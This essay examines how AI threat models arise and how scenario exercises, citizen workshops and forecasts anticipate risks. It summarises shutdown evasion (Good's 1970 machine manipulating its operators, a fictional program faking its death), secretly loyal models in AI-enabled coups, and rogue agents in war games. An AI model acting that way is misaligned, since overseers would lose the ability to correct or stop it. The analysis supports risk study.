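Breaking Defense describes a US Army exercise in which executives from 14 technology companies joined US Cyber Command to respond to a crisis set in 2027. An adversary used AI to launch repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, perhaps too quickly for human defenders to keep up. Afterwards, the Army secretary's cyber adviser asked whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation, with more tolerance for risk in a conflict than in peacetime. If it did, the Army would deliberately give its AI systems more control when errors would matter most, which could lead to loss of control.

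### Do the designers write the findings?

Critics object that a game mostly reflects its designers' assumptions. Smith and colleagues provide some support for this, saying that the team emphasised loss of control because the possible harm is so large, although it is unclear how it would come about. The designers also wrote the options that the players' imaginary staff presented to them. All four groups discussed shutting down machines, but the scenario already included shutting down digital systems, so we can learn little from their agreement.

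The menu could also easily lead officials under time pressure to overlook options it leaves out, just as the students and mechanics overlooked what was missing from the shortened fault tree.

Girven replies that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues argue similarly that because nobody agrees on what AGI is or how it will affect national security, governments will probably make much of their policy in response to particular incidents. Governments can prepare for such incidents, they argue, without knowing which one will happen. Whether role-play predicts what people really do and how well pandemic exercises have worked are separate questions.

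The reply works for some findings. Backup communications would help in a cyberattack by a state, an accident or a hurricane, so it hardly matters if the designers were wrong about rogue AI. The same goes for the other measures that players recommended regardless of the attacker. But a weapon for use against rogue agents, or rules for fighting them, would be much less useful if the real crisis took another form, and developing them would take money and attention away from preparing for that crisis. Recommendations that depend more on the second turn therefore need more evidence from outside the game.

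The AI Futures Project makes a different case for scenarios in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025). Its researchers think that many proposals for managing AGI turn out to be flawed when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. A gap in the story shows where the proposal needs work. This is a good test of whether a policy has been thought through, and it doesn't require the story to come true. But the writer still decides what is plausible, so someone with different assumptions could reach the opposite conclusion about the same policy.

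Designers can also leave some decisions to an AI agent. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran an exercise in which a bipartisan group of members of Congress played the US government and an AI agent played the Chinese government. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. With such an agent, the exercise depends less on the organisers' guesses about China, but the agent may repeat China's past behaviour too readily.

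RAND's plans for future runs of Robot Insurgency would test the assumptions more directly. Some players may be able to identify the attacker quickly, or may face a version in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. If players who can identify the attacker quickly no longer drift towards a confrontation with China, uncertainty about the attacker probably pushed the others in that direction. If they still drift towards one, investment in attribution won't be enough to prevent it.

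With a smaller change, RAND could use the same exercise to identify threats as well as study responses. At the end of the first turn, before anyone reveals the cause, each player could privately write down who or what they think carried out the attack, and by which steps. This would give RAND a dozen or so explanations, including the designers' own (rogue agents), and would add about ten minutes to each session.

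## How well have these methods anticipated real events?

Most harms people describe in AI workshops and exercises haven't happened yet, so nobody can check them. In several cases from earlier technologies and disasters, where the outcome is known, people with practical experience or players in an exercise spotted real problems in advance. They had more trouble getting anyone to act on what they knew. There is also good evidence that detailed stories make people worse at judging how likely something is.

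### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Scientists first said it would have no effect. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks. The last restrictions on British farms ended in 2012, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026).

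Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, traces the scientists' mistake to their reliance on studies of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept absorbing it and the lambs continued to ingest it.

The farmers noticed faults in the experts' plans, but not the error about the soil, which came to light over the next two years as contamination stayed high. In one experiment, scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on fenced plots of hillside and planned to compare the sheep from each plot. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep their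 lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days".

The warning about valley grass describes a new pathway, in the sense that the threat needs a different safeguard. The harm comes from the response to the radiation, so better measurements of caesium in lambs would not prevent it.

Many farmers also doubted that all the caesium came from Chernobyl, because the Sellafield nuclear complex was nearby and had had a serious fire in 1957. Scientists insisted that they could recognise Chernobyl's caesium by its mix of isotopes. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were partly right, though their reasons varied in quality. Some had compared official maps and found inconsistencies,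 while others simply distrusted people who had kept the fire secret.

The case shows that people without scientific training can know things that scientists need. It is weaker evidence for citizen workshops, because nobody had asked these farmers to imagine a future. Their knowledge came from years of working with their sheep and from watching scientists take measurements on their land. Forty randomly chosen residents of Cumbria would probably not have known about the fences. For an AI system that schedules hospital staff, the equivalent of the farmers would be the nurses on the ward.

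Consulting different experts might also have helped. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known the contamination would last and had told the government, which paid more attention to physicists' methods. Wynne studied the dispute after much of the outcome was known and did not count how often the farmers' objections were wrong, so we can't calculate a success rate for either side.

### Citizens' visions and expert reports

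From 2008 to 2011, the European CIVISTI project asked citizens to describe futures they would like. Experts and stakeholders turned the descriptions into recommendations for research policy, which the citizens then ranked. A larger successor, CIMULACT, ran from 2015 to 2018. More than 1,000 people in 30 European countries wrote 179 visions, and citizens, experts and stakeholders together developed them into 46 research topics.

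Members of CIMULACT's own team tested whether those topics differed from what experts would have suggested. They chose 16 expert reports that also aimed to inform European research policy. For each topic, they counted how many of the reports covered it and judged how closely the reports' aims matched the citizens' aims, then multiplied the two results. If half the reports covered a topic and their aims matched the citizens' halfway, the topic scored 25 per cent. No topic reached 50 per cent, and only 12 of the 46 reached 25 per cent.

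The citizens and the expert reports often covered the same subjects. Thirteen of the 16 expert reports discussed big data, as the citizens did, but the citizens also wanted training so that people could use data in their own communities, and ways to use data in collective decisions. Three-quarters of the expert reports covered personalised healthcare, but they rarely mentioned that doctors and patients would have to learn new skills. If we treat these differences as findings about risk, most are differences of emphasis within a known category. The need for new skills could be a new pathway to harm, since a patient can be harmed by misreading an accurate health monitor.

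The team concluded that the citizens' results were distinctive enough to justify the expense. But nobody scored the expert reports against one another as a baseline, and two of those might also match less than halfway. Experts had also helped write the "citizen" topics, and the scorers acknowledge that they had run the project themselves.

Above all, the test measured whether the two agendas differed, not whether either was right. CIVISTI's recommendations are now about 15 years old, so researchers could check this by mixing them with recommendations from expert reports of the same years. People who didn't know where each recommendation came from would then judge which problems had become important.

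### Pandemic exercises before Covid

Exercises can be tested more directly, because governments rehearsed a pandemic several times shortly before a real one. In Clade X, held in Washington in May 2018, ten people prominent in national security or epidemic response played US government leaders. In the scenario, an extremist group released an engineered virus that killed 150 million people within a year, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018).

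The Crimson Contagion exercise was larger and more practical. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran it over four days in August 2019, with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists brought a new strain of influenza back from China. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists what went wrong.

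Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* compared these and other exercises with the first months of Covid. Later, with almost three years of the pandemic to look back on, Stern, in *What The Pandemic Simulations Missed*, added problems that took longer to appear. The table combines their comparisons with the HHS findings:

| Problem | Before Covid | During Covid |
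|---|---|---|
| The department in charge can't direct other departments | Found in Crimson Contagion | Disorganised federal response |
| Masks and other equipment run short | Found in both exercises | Shortages |
| Travel bans don't stop the virus | Found in Clade X | Leaky travel bans |
| A vaccine takes too long | More than 20 months in Clade X | First vaccines in under a year |
| The first diagnostic tests fail | Missed | Weeks of delay |
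| National leaders reject health advice | Missed | Happened in the United States and elsewhere |
| People turn against masks and vaccines | Underestimated | Widespread political backlash |
| New variants prolong the crisis | Missed | Happened repeatedly |

The first three rows are problems that exercises found and governments failed to fix. The government had little time to act on Crimson Contagion, because HHS finished its report in January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of Covid. Nobody could have built mask factories by then, although HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the administration had done little about many of the lessons. Clade X's organisers had published their recommendations, including faster vaccine development and a stronger public health system, 20 months before the pandemic reached the United States.

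Britain had even longer to prepare. In October 2016, more than 950 officials and others took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the organisers concluded that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". By June 2020 the government had completed eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*.

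Eight months before Cygnus, players in Exercise Alice faced an outbreak of MERS, a deadly respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, with 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. They discussed using hotels for isolation and asked how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced a list of 12 actions, including a briefing on South Korea and a plan comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody completed the briefing or the plan.

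The UK Covid-19 Inquiry identified a further failure, distinct from missing a risk or ignoring one. Officials had reports from two exercises, Alice and Cygnus, but never asked what they would do about a new coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza. As a result, no British exercise tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Alice involved a coronavirus but only a limited outbreak. Cygnus involved an influenza pandemic, but it began in the seventh week, too late for players to practise stopping the virus.

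Crimson Contagion's starting point also helps explain what it missed. Play began 47 days after the scenario's first American case, when the virus had been identified and the emergency declared, so it was hard for players to discover that the first tests might not work. In February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent laboratories a faulty test, and other laboratories waited until the end of the month for permission to use their own. Kelly Wroblewski, an infectious-disease director at the Association of Public Health Laboratories who had played in Crimson Contagion, told Scientific American that specialists had always known testing was complicated but that simulations often overlooked it. At least one player therefore had the right knowledge, but the task gave her little reason to use it. RAND's exercise about rogue AI agents also begins after the attack, so its players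 may learn little about how the agents could have been detected.

The political problem was missed for a similar reason. In a simulated crisis meeting, players advise a government that is assumed to want advice. Inviting different players would not have changed that assumption, but a question in the script about what they would do if the President contradicted them in public the next day could have changed it.

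Exercises did better than one prominent expert rating. In 2019 specialists ranked the United States first of 195 countries in the Global Health Security Index, which scores preparedness on more than 100 factors, and gave it credit for its excellent laboratories. The Crimson Contagion exercise showed that the department leading the response had too little money for it and no means of directing other departments. This is useful evidence for role-play because both methods were applied to the same country in the same year, although to answer different questions.

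Hindsight can make exercises look more impressive than they were, however. Institutions ran dozens of them over two decades, and reviewers remember the ones that resembled Covid. Nobody had written down every prediction in advance and counted the failures. *Simulation exercises and after action reviews*, an analysis of reports from 2016 to 2019, found that the main problems in those reports, such as confused command and inadequate infection control, reappeared in the pandemic. But the same problems appear in most epidemics, so predicting them takes little foresight. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* suggests that years of practice for influenza may even have left countries less ready for other viruses.

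### Fake recordings and elections

One of the few sets of fictional AI scenarios with a deadline concerns deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI. *How could deepfakes impact the 2020 U.S. elections?* (Diakopoulos and Johnson, 2019) describes seven, ranging from faked scandalous audio to voter intimidation and invented corruption among journalists. A longer academic version, *Anticipating and Addressing the Ethical Implications of Deepfakes*, develops eight. Diakopoulos and Johnson used the scenarios to work out who might be harmed, including voters, candidates and the electoral system itself, and what could be done about it.

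Deepfakes played little part in the 2020 election. Misleading videos circulated widely, but most were ordinary edits or real clips with false captions. The scenarios would have been wrong as a forecast for that year.

Three years later, events began to resemble them. Days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, somebody released fake audio in which a party leader and a well-known journalist seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The recording combined two of the themes from 2019, scandalous audio and a corrupt journalist. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The callers misled voters instead of threatening them, but similarly aimed to keep them at home.

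Diakopoulos and Johnson therefore described real threats but placed them in too early an election. They did well at identifying threats, but this isn't clearly a success for fiction as a method. Both specialized in media and technology ethics, and others were already warning about fake recordings in elections, so an expert survey in 2019 might have produced the same list.

Tech Policy Press' *Confronting the Threat of Deepfakes in Politics* reports another case from 2023, in which a political advertisement in Iowa used an AI-generated version of Donald Trump's voice to criticise the state's governor. The words appeared to come from something Trump had posted online. This kind of deception is easy to overlook, because a fact-checker who asked only whether Trump had expressed that opinion would have approved the advertisement. Voters would need a label to know that the voice was AI-generated.

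It is much harder to establish whether any of these recordings changed an election result. According to the Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes*, their effect on the 2024 American presidential election is difficult to quantify. A scenario that ends with a candidate losing because of such a recording may therefore never get a definite score, even if everything before the loss comes true.

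### Acting out a conflict

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested role-play under conditions that allow forecasts to be scored. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) used six real conflicts, disguised so that people wouldn't recognise them. One was a pay dispute involving nurses, and in another, artists occupied a museum to demand government support. Some participants, mostly students, each played someone in the conflict, met the other side and argued until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Green counted that outcome as their forecast. Other students read the same description and predicted the outcome without role-playing. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, also made forecasts.

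| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Role-play | 64% |
| Game theorists | 37% |
| Unaided judgment by students | 28% |

Participants chose from a short list of possible decisions, and the students who used unaided judgment did about as well as chance.

Green and J. Scott Armstrong later tested whether people could get the same benefit by thinking hard about each side's position. In *Role thinking* (2011), students who did this for nine conflicts were right 33 per cent of the time, and more experienced participants from a naval postgraduate school were right 31 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time, while groups that acted out the conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time. In this research, the task affected accuracy much more than who took part. The benefit of acting out a conflict apparently came from having to respond to another person who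 wanted something different.

Critics of the 2002 study objected to the choice of conflicts. Green had selected them instead of drawing them at random, and three had already appeared in Armstrong's research on role-play. If a researcher picks conflicts with surprising outcomes, unaided judgment will do badly, and a method that sometimes produces surprises will look good. Game theory may also suit some kinds of dispute better than others. Green added two more conflicts in 2005, and role-play still did best, with about 62 per cent correct. This addresses the worry that the first result was a fluke, but not the objection about sampling.

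These results don't transfer directly to exercises about AI. Green's participants faced opponents with understandable aims, such as higher pay. Nobody knows what a rogue AI agent would want, so a person who plays one is mostly guessing. The format often differs too. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, all the players advise the same government, and none of them speaks for China. Green's results suggest that predicting how Beijing would react to an accusation calls for a separate team to play China and negotiate with the first.

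Participants in this form of role-play also rate possibilities more than they identify them, because Green supplied the list of decisions. However, this role-play method is the only use of acting or storytelling described here that improved predictions in a controlled comparison.

### Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

Reading or writing a story usually makes forecasts less accurate. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters at a conference. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The first group's average answer was 0.14 per cent, and the second group's was 0.47 per cent.

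An invasion followed by a diplomatic break cannot be more likely than a diplomatic break alone, because the break happens in both cases. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call the error of judging the combination more likely the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives people a reason for the break, so the whole sequence is easier to imagine. Each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to be entirely correct.

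Some psychologists, notably Gerd Gigerenzer, reply that the questions mislead people. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean "plausible", and fewer people make the error when they estimate how many cases out of 100 would fit each description. This objection matters most for the best-known versions of the experiment, in which people rank a list of statements. It explains less about the forecasters at the conference, who gave numerical probabilities and saw only one of the two questions.

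Philip Tetlock, who studies political forecasting, found a related problem among experts working through scenarios. In a study described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists considered several possible futures for Canada, including the separation of Quebec, and for Japan. Only one future in each set could happen, so the probabilities should have added up to one. After the experts had explored the scenarios in detail, the total was considerably higher. Experts who drew on many different ideas were usually the better forecasters, but they inflated their estimates more than those who relied on a single big theory, because they could see how almost anything might happen.

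Here is how that might look in a workshop on fake recordings. Participants estimate the chances of three outcomes at the next election, then write a story about each and estimate again. The numbers are invented:

| Outcome | Before the stories | After the stories | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fake recording gets wide attention | 70% | 60% | 44% |
| One does, and most voters learn in time that it is fake | 20% | 40% | 30% |
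| One does, and most voters don't learn in time | 10% | 35% | 26% |
| Total | 100% | 135% | 100% |

The second set of estimates adds up to 135 per cent, which is impossible because exactly one of the outcomes must occur. An organiser can divide each figure by 1.35 to bring the total back to 100, but this doesn't remove the effect of the stories. After rescaling, the most alarming outcome is at 26 per cent instead of 10, although the participants have learned no new facts about elections.

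Estimating each step of a story separately helps. Suppose a story requires a fake to appear in the last two days (50 per cent), broadcasters to repeat it before checking (40 per cent if it does), and the result to be close enough for the fake to matter (10 per cent if both happen). The chance of the whole sequence is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. Each step sounds believable, so readers who judged the story as a whole might well have said 20 per cent.

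This distorts how people rate threats more than how they identify them. Someone compiling a list needs to know whether a threat could happen and whether existing safeguards would stop it. The details of a story help with both, and if the threat turns out to be very unlikely, the list is only one line too long. But someone dividing a budget according to probability may take money from a dull, common problem to deal with a vivid, rare one. Identification suffers too if organisers use the ratings to shorten the list, because they may remove the dull problems.

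A higher estimate after a story can sometimes be more accurate, though. In the fault-tree experiments, people gave too little weight to causes that the diagram left out, so describing a neglected cause in detail might bring their estimate closer to the truth. Researchers can't tell from the increase alone whether the story corrected an oversight or created an exaggeration. It is therefore safer to have one group write the stories and another rate the threats from short, plain descriptions of similar length.

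### Scored forecasts of AI progress

Experts who made numerical forecasts about AI have mostly made a different error, underestimating how fast it would improve. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's results on several tests. They expected the best system to score about 13 per cent on the MATH problems by June 2022, but it scored 50 per cent.

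Specialists and superforecasters made similar errors in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Both groups underestimated how well AI would do on three benchmarks, and they made a larger mistake about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of a gold medal by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

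A single surprise doesn't prove that a forecast of 8.6 per cent was bad, because events with that probability happen about once in twelve attempts. The shared direction of the errors is more worrying. However, the errors are not fully independent, since the same general improvement in AI raised all the scores, so the four errors amount mostly to one important misjudgment about speed.

*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that researchers at the AI Futures Project developed partly through tabletop exercises, overestimated the pace of AI progress in 2025. When the project checked the scenario's predictions for that year, it found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The project could calculate this because the scenario included dates and quantities, which most fiction about AI lacks.

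These scores measure how well people predicted what AI systems would be able to do, not whether those abilities would cause harm. The experts' record therefore gives little reason to trust their probabilities of catastrophe, though it suggests that threats requiring a particular capability could arrive sooner than they expect.

Scenario writers and workshop participants have hardly any scored record to compare with this one, because nobody asks them for predictions that could be proved wrong. Organisers could cheaply start one by asking each participant, at the end of a session, to name one event from their story that a stranger could verify within two years, such as a court case over a fake recording or a school withdrawing an AI tutor. The participants would then estimate the chance of each event, as would experts and lay people who hadn't read the stories. Two years later, the organisers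 could count how many events had happened and check whose estimates were closest and which events no expert had listed beforehand.

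## Where did the AI threat models now in use come from?

Discussions of AI catastrophe return to five threat models: takeover by a system with the wrong aims, a biological attack planned with AI's help, seizure of power by a small group that controls AI, gradual loss of human influence, and a war brought on by a race to build AI. Individuals proposed nearly all of them in essays, lectures and novels, and surveys of experts came later. None seems to have started in a formal survey or a public workshop. Governments and companies later included only some of the five in the lists that guide their work.

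### From a letter to a lecture

In June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed "Darwin Among the Machines". Its author, Samuel Butler, was a sheep farmer who had been reading *On the Origin of Species*. He argued that people were improving machines so steadily that machines would eventually become the superior race, and he recommended destroying them all. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) puts this letter first in a timeline of ideas about AI catastrophe.

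Butler later reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon*. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control eventually, as in *Erewhon*. *Irony with a Point*, a study of Turing's remarks about intelligent machines, notes that the passage was partly about intellectuals who feared for their jobs. The study's title suggests that Turing may not have meant it as a plain forecast.

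Neither Butler nor Turing explained in much detail how a takeover would work, but the statistician I. J. Good supplied some of the missing steps. In 1959 Good wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, which would lead to an "explosion" of ability, and that it was important to give such machines the aim of serving people. A 1965 paper made the argument famous. In 1970 Good considered switching off the power as a safeguard. The machine could guard against this by recommending its own operators, having them paid well, and choosing older ones who didn't worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people should pay attention to the machine's motives, which is still the central idea in research on misaligned AI.

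### The other four

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a classification of threats to humanity's existence that contained early versions of two more threat models. In one, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and forms a world government. In the other, competition slowly erodes human potential or values.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes in more detail how a small group could seize power. Coups normally need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. AI systems could do their work without refusing, could be secretly loyal to one person, or could give a few people abilities that others lack. Its proposed remedies include testing models for hidden loyalties and ensuring that no single person controls the most capable ones.

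More people contributed to the idea of gradual loss. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander imagined automated companies that trade with one another and no longer need people. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which AI helps people get whatever they can measure at the expense of what they can't. He rejected the "stereotyped image" of a malicious system that suddenly gains a decisive advantage.

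Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them, and that AI could reduce this need even if every system followed its instructions. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. In the paper's account, firms replace workers with AI to keep up with competitors that do the same. People then earn less, so companies have less reason to make what people want. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits instead of wages, so they have less to lose by ignoring citizens, and AI-assisted policing makes protest less effective. Redistribution would help people buy food, but it would also make them depend on a state they can no longer influence.

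That last point makes the threat hard to address by testing models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* turns the scenario into a flowchart that runs from AI capability through widespread use and lost jobs to people who can't afford to live. It places much of the risk management at the later steps, in how society adopts AI and supports people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. If a financial crisis or a political revolt could interrupt either process, the pathway needs an extra step to explain why it doesn't.

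The threat of war has a less certain origin. In 1966 a writer named Cade argued that nations would have to hand decisions to superhuman machines or be dominated by nations that had, and that this would end in a world dictatorship. That year D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, a novel in which the American and Soviet governments race to build superintelligent computers and one of the computers takes over. Both describe a race, but neither race ends in war between the competitors. Allan Dafoe's research agenda on AI governance (2018) is a better candidate for the first clear statement of the threat. Also in 2018, RAND published a paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn on AI and nuclear war. It drew on workshops where specialists considered whether AI that could locate hidden missiles would tempt a country to strike first. None of the five comes closer to having started in an organised group exercise,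 although the workshops were more about nuclear deterrence than a race to build AI.

The origin of the threat model for AI-assisted biological attack is the hardest to establish. John O'Brien and Cassidy Nelson discussed the combined risks of AI and biotechnology in the journal *Health Security* in 2020, but others may have done so earlier. Experiments then drew much more attention to the danger. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to look for new medicines, reported that when they made their software reward toxicity instead of penalising it, it proposed about 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including known nerve agents. They tried this because a conference on weapons control had asked them how somebody could misuse their work. They had known enough to see the threat for years, but admitted that they had never thought about misuse before. Although their experiment concerned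 chemical weapons, experts in biology can also miss a threat they have the knowledge to recognise until somebody asks about it.

| Threat model | Earlier outline | First clear statement | Type of source | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a misaligned system | Butler (1863), Turing (1951) | Good (1959, 1970) | Individual argument, with some help from fiction | Fairly secure |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Not traced | O'Brien and Nelson (2020) | Individual argument, then experiments | Very uncertain |
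| Seizure of power by a small group | Cade (1966), for a nation | Bostrom (2002) | Individual argument | Uncertain |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Butler (1863), Bostrom (2002) | *What failure looks like* (2019) | Individual argument | Uncertain, because Alexander (2016) comes close |
| War brought on by an AI race | Cade and Jones (1966), for the race | Dafoe (2018) | Individual argument, with expert workshops the same year | Uncertain |

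The attributions depend on what counts as a clear statement. Butler would get credit for two of the five if describing the outcome were enough, but the credit would go to much later works if every step had to be described. Published ideas are also more likely to be recorded. If a factory worker in 1970 told a union meeting that computers would one day make workers too weak to bargain, no timeline would include it.

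### Do surveys only rank what individuals proposed?

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, ac and jonasschuett sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option.

The organisers picked the five scenarios because they were the most prominent in earlier discussions. Two came from Christiano's essay. The survey referred readers to Dafoe for the war scenario and to a 2016 piece by Holden Karnofsky for misuse. On average, respondents rated the five about equally likely, although individual researchers had strong and conflicting opinions, according to a summary of the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. This result is useful to a funder who was about to spend everything on one scenario.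 But the survey could hardly have added a sixth. A respondent who put 30 per cent on "other" showed that the list was incomplete, but the percentage didn't describe the missing threat.

The Delphi panel's 24 risks also came from published frameworks, so the claim that expert surveys mostly rank existing proposals holds for both. This is because of the task experts are given, not because they lack ideas. Good, Bostrom and Christiano would all have qualified for an expert panel, and they produced threat models when they could choose the question and write at length.

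The absence of public participation from the table is also weaker evidence than it looks. Studies of public stories and workshops about generative AI began around 2023, when all five threat models had already been published, so these studies could not have been the source of any of them.

Muehlhauser had hoped to find a good idea in the old literature that he hadn't met elsewhere, but he didn't. When a reader asked whether the history was worth the effort, he replied that it could also show how often people reach the same conclusions independently. Cade and Jones may be an example.

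### Did fiction supply the outlines?

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky wrote in the foreword to Drexler's *Engines Of Creation*, a book about nanotechnology, that science fiction writers such as Jules Verne, H. G. Wells and Isaac Asimov had made the most successful forecasts of technology. Four of the 13 dated entries in Muehlhauser's timeline rely on fiction, so fiction clearly contributed something. It is less clear that novelists provided only outlines and that theorists later worked out the mechanisms.

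Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) fits that description. Its robots grow in power and kill everyone but one man, and a safety engineer would learn little from the plot. Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) already explains how the harm happens. Its machines must serve and obey people and guard them from harm, and they apply this rule so thoroughly that they interfere with every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. The danger comes from a well-meant instruction that leaves out most of what people value, and machines that obeyed it better would do more harm.

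Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) is even more detailed. A program learns to break into computers and spread. It improves its own intelligence, tries to survive and acquire resources, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret before turning on people. Each step suggests a different safeguard, such as better network security or a way to confirm that a deleted program is gone. Decades later, theorists described much the same steps in general terms.

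A resemblance doesn't prove influence, however. Muehlhauser described the novel's plot in terms that Bostrom was about to publish, which makes the match look closer than it might have in 1977. Turing's mention of *Erewhon* is firmer evidence of influence, but Butler had argued the point in a newspaper before putting it in a novel, so the idea went from argument to fiction and back to argument. Christiano presented gradual loss as a correction to the popular story of a machine revolt.

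### How the lists that guide action choose their risks

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing governments have to a shared account of the evidence. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) covers eight risks: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and threats to human autonomy.

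The first edition also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The second leaves them out because it covers only "emerging risks", meaning those at the frontier of AI capabilities, not because anyone had shown that they were no longer problems. This scope follows a declaration governments made at a 2023 summit in Britain and is meant to complement a United Nations panel with a wider remit.

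More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the panel helps shape the scope and reviews drafts. About 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies also reviewed the text. The published process has no step for members of the public to contribute, although some of the civil society groups presumably speak for them.

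The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, had a more open process. Independent experts wrote it, and about a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on drafts. The participants volunteered and most already followed AI policy, so this was a consultation of interested parties, not a citizens' assembly. Companies that sign the safety chapter must always assess four risks from their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, but the EU's AI Act counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most capable models.

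Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, is unusually open about how it selects risks. OpenAI tracks a risk closely if it meets five conditions:

1. There is a plausible pathway to severe harm.
2. OpenAI can measure the relevant ability in a model.
3. The harm is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
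4. The harm was not already possible with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm is immediate or beyond remedy.

OpenAI's framework tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. An earlier version also tracked persuasion, but OpenAI dropped it and said it would handle the problem through other policies. A few months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own *Frontier Safety Framework*. The two companies had much the same evidence but made opposite decisions about whether this risk belonged in their frameworks. Google DeepMind starts from ways a model could cause severe harm and works out the minimum ability a model would need to cause it. Company staff developed both frameworks with outside experts, and neither framework includes a role for the public in choosing the categories.

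Here is how the five threat models fare on three of these lists:

| Threat model | *International AI Safety Report* (2026) | EU code (2025) | OpenAI's tracked categories (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a misaligned system | Yes | Yes | Partly, through self-improvement |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seizure of power by a small group | No heading | Not among the four | No |
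| Gradual loss of human influence | Partly, under jobs and autonomy | Not among the four | No |
| War brought on by an AI race | No heading | Not among the four | No |

The missing threats had advocates in the group that wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, including Davidson and Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, and Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The best-represented threats are those an evaluator can look for in a single model. The others depend on what governments, companies and voters do with models that may be working perfectly.

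### A list built from incidents

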